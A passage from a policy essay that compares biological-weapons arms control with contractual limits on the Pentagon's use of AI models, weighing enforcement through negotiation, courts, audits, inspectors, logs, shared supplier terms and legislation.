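A critic could answer that the comparison assumes agreement that does not exist. The purpose test works as a definition because governments have renounced biological weapons, so nobody has to argue whether spreading anthrax is a legitimate aim. The Pentagon has not renounced autonomous weapons, and choosing targets is part of its lawful work. On this view, Anthropic's bans were closer to the conditions a seller attaches to a sale, and biosecurity offers little guidance on conditions the buyer thinks are wrong.

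This objection is right about where to draw the line. Nothing in the history of biological weapons shows that a lethal weapon needs a human to approve each target. The objection is less convincing about compliance, because secrecy and self-judgment cause the same problems under any rule. The lack of agreement also makes poor compliance more likely, because if officials stretched the limits of a ban that their government had publicly accepted, they would probably stretch those of a ban they resented at least as far.

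### Four ways a restriction can hold

People who ask whether a use restriction can hold may mean whether it will survive negotiation, whether a court would enforce it, whether the customer will obey it, or whether rival suppliers will adopt it. A restriction can succeed in one of these ways and fail in the others.

Checking whether a restriction survived negotiation would require the signed contract and every later amendment. The restriction would have to forbid something the law allows and remain in the text after the customer had asked to remove it. Such evidence is scarce. Biddle reports that The Intercept sued to get more than 400 pages of documents about the Pentagon's AI contracts, many of them heavily redacted.

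In negotiations over biological weapons, broad promises survived more easily than ways to check them. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention kept its sweeping ban but had no automatic investigations, and the United States later rejected inspection visits. If military AI contracts follow the same pattern, they will keep general statements against surveillance or autonomous weapons but lose the audits. OpenAI's contract fits this prediction only partly, because its clause on purchased data became more specific after signing. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) attributes that change to public anger, including a user boycott and an open letter from employees of OpenAI and Google. Public pressure of this kind can strengthen only the terms that the public is able to read.

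Restrictions also have to last. Rosen points out in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the administration accepted Anthropic's restrictions in July 2025 but changed its policy six months later.

The best evidence that a court would enforce a restriction would be a judgment against the government for breaking one. The 2026 dispute has not produced such a judgment; the courts ruled on Anthropic's exclusion. The next best evidence would be a contract that specifies which court hears disputes and what it may order. Tillipman explains that these terms matter because Anthropic's July 2025 award was an "other transaction", a flexible kind of agreement outside the main federal procurement rules. The usual statute on contract disputes does not cover these agreements, so the supplier has only the procedures and remedies it negotiated. Under an ordinary federal contract,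 the supplier would typically have to keep working during the dispute and would usually receive money at the end, perhaps two years later, which would not undo a strike or erase a profile.

The record on biological weapons gives little reason to expect courts to do more against a state. The Security Council has never ordered an investigation under the Biological Weapons Convention. Domestic courts can, however, enforce biological rules against individuals. American prosecutors, for example, can charge someone who possesses a dangerous agent without a good reason. The equivalent for AI would be a case against a contractor. Anthropic could more plausibly sue one of its platform partners than stop the Pentagon, because the partners agreed to its usage policy. It would still need to prove what happened on a classified network.

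That proof would also show whether the customer obeys. Good evidence would include complete records of use, an independent audit of a sample, or consistent accounts from people who worked on the system. A lack of reported violations is weak evidence of compliance if no outsider can check. Amodei said he knew of no operation that the two bans had obstructed. That could be true if the customer complied fully, committed breaches that nobody reported, or never wanted the forbidden uses.

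In the biological cases, outsiders usually learned about questionable work late, and more often from a defector or a reporter than from an inspector. For military AI, this suggests that the first solid evidence of a breach will probably come from an employee, an officer or a journalist, perhaps years afterwards. Legal protection for those sources may do more for compliance than adding qualifiers to the contract.

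A restriction has spread to rivals if several suppliers have signed the same binding terms and at least one of them has given up a sale to keep to them. Public statements of support are weaker evidence, because a company gives up almost nothing by making them. DNA synthesis is the closest biological example, since careless sellers could undercut those that screened orders voluntarily. In AI, the pressure is similar and the customer is much larger. Tillipman quotes Sam Altman telling OpenAI staff that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, would in effect tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want."

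### The effect of a replacement supplier

In an ordinary market, a restriction changes what a customer does only if switching suppliers would be harder than accepting the limit. Switching was difficult for the Pentagon in early 2026. Emil Michael called the discovery of its dependence on Claude "a whoa moment" for the department's leaders (Fortune, 2026).

The Pentagon switched anyway because it wanted the same terms from every supplier, so it would have lost more than the two forbidden uses by accepting Anthropic's bans. Unlike a private customer, it could also make the switch less disruptive by ordering Anthropic to keep supplying Claude during the move. The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026). This came more than seven months after Hegseth's order and later than the Pentagon's end-of-August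 target, because Claude was part of several systems. The refusal ended Anthropic's participation, but it could at most delay the uses Anthropic wanted to prevent.

Michael has since called it a mistake to rely on one model, whoever makes it, because the leading developer can change within months. According to Vincent, he also told reporters that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster. Michael had good reason to praise the replacements, but the argument for several suppliers is sound even if he exaggerated. Wei and Shu propose a formal test of whether any military system's mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy or withdrew. A single company's refusal would have little effect on an army that passes this test.

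When several suppliers offer suitable models, a restriction can prevent a use only if all of them keep it. Suppose there are four such suppliers, each with an 80 percent chance of refusing to drop a ban. If they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. In practice they do not decide independently, because once one supplier accepts, the others lose sales by refusing without preventing the use, so each has less reason to hold out. Even if all four refused, the Pentagon could turn to an open-weight model.

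Replacements also weaken the democratic objection to a supplier's refusal, so use restrictions are most effective when that objection is strongest.

Biology has a weaker version of the same problem. A US agency can stop an experiment by withholding money only if the scientist has no other funder, and the horsepox team had another funder. But few scientists can easily replace a large government grant, whereas the Pentagon already had agreements with three other leading developers before the dispute began.

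### Reviewing projects before deployment

If nobody can review every prompt, a reviewer could approve projects instead. The application would describe the office, the data, the software that receives the model's answers and the point at which a person decides. This would solve part of the vehicle problem, because the reviewer could see that the list of coordinates went straight to a drone, which no classifier could learn from the prompt.

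Armed forces can build on existing legal reviews of new weapons. A protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to conduct these reviews, and the United States, which has not ratified it, conducts them under its own policy. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues that governments should also use purchasing, since a contract can turn a legal aim into a technical requirement before anyone builds the system. A contract could, for example, require that software never pass coordinates to a weapon without a recorded human decision.

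The history of biology research oversight shows that such a review needs a clear trigger and a reviewer who did not propose the project. After the H5N1 dispute, the US health department corrected its earlier mistake of waiting until publication and began to review certain bird flu proposals before funding them. In the wider 2017 system, the agencies that wanted to fund the work also decided which projects to refer for review, and they referred very few. A military version could fail in the same way if each command decided whether its own project was sensitive. A better trigger would be a fact that a clerk can check, such as whether the model's output goes to a targeting system or its input includes data on Americans.

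Approval would also have to expire when the project changed, since one new connection can turn a flood-mapping tool into a targeting tool. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends review throughout the life of a research project for similar reasons. Repeated review takes staff. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the Pentagon's AI strategy, warns that officials have gained wider power to waive requirements while retirements and job cuts shrink the workforce that should use that power carefully.

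### Inspectors with clearance and logs for an inspector general

Inspectors with security clearances could check whether a project still matched its approval. They would need access to the customer's software as well as the model, the right to choose their own samples, and someone outside the programme to report to. Inspectors with enough power can expose a false purpose, as they did in Iraq. But the failed 2001 protocol shows that a government will readily refuse inspectors to protect its biodefence secrets.

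Daley explains that better inspection does not remove this conflict, because the records that prove compliance also reveal how a country works, and improved analysis lets an inspector infer more from the same data. He recommends limiting what inspectors can collect and keep, and letting a trusted panel publish its conclusions without its methods. He is writing about an agreement between the United States and China, but the conflict should be milder inside one country, because an American inspector with a security clearance is not a foreign spy. Oversight of military AI could therefore work better in this respect than the Biological Weapons Convention.

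An inspector general, who audits a government department from within, would be a natural choice for the job. The health department's inspector general showed that such audits can work by uncovering serious failures in NIH's handling of the EcoHealth grants, but the audit appeared years after the research. At the Pentagon, the law also lets the defence secretary block the inspector general's audits of operational plans and intelligence on national security grounds, with notice to Congress.

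The audit would depend on good logs. Wei and Shu's design would leave the logs with the state, so someone would have to make sure that no official could quietly delete them. SIPRI (2026) considers distributed ledgers, which are shared records designed to expose later changes, for a similar purpose in biological laboratories. A ledger can protect an entry once it is made, but it can't show whether the person who clicked "approve" looked at the target.

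Random audits are more likely to catch frequent violations than rare ones. Suppose an inspector picks 10,000 of 1,000,000 logged requests at random. If ten requests broke the contract, the inspector has about a 10 percent chance of picking at least one of them. If a prohibited surveillance programme made 1,000 of the requests, the chance is above 99.9 percent. Random audits would therefore work much better for enforcing Anthropic's surveillance ban than for detecting a single use of an autonomous weapon. To detect that, the inspector should examine every system that connects a model to a weapon.

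No calculation can determine how many missed violations are acceptable. Daley recalls that in 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the Soviet Union offered three. Both numbers were political judgments, and the treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests. A supplier and the Pentagon would have to make a similar judgment, and either could use the remaining uncertainty as an excuse to reject any audit.

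### Shared minimum terms

Suppliers could try to stop the Pentagon from playing them off against each other by agreeing on minimum terms. They would need identical wording, enough members that the Pentagon could not easily replace them, and a way to comply with competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals. The Pentagon would also have to accept the terms. The January memorandum tells it to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications, so it would refuse a common ban on autonomous weapons as it refused Anthropic's. The government may extend this approach to civilian departments, since Tillipman reports that the agency that buys for them has drafted a similar clause.

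Experience with DNA synthesis screening suggests that suppliers can agree on a procedure more easily than they can make everyone follow it. The government used its purchasing power to extend that screening, but in military AI its purchasing power currently works against supplier limits.

The Pentagon might be more likely to accept terms about records than terms about purpose. A duty to log human approvals and keep the logs for an inspector would not forbid any lawful operation, so it would not conflict directly with an "all lawful uses" clause. It would also help the Pentagon investigate its own mistakes. It would not give Anthropic the two bans it wanted, but the logs would provide evidence of how the military uses these models, which Congress would need to write a ban of its own.

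Legislation is the only one of these remedies that would bind every supplier at once. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation proposes that Congress set the legal boundaries for military AI while the Pentagon writes its own doctrine on human control, auditing and accountability. This division is sensible, but experience with biological weapons suggests that Congress would also have to decide who checks the Pentagon's compliance. If the Pentagon alone wrote, interpreted and audited its doctrine, the arrangement would have the same weakness as the biodefence declarations.
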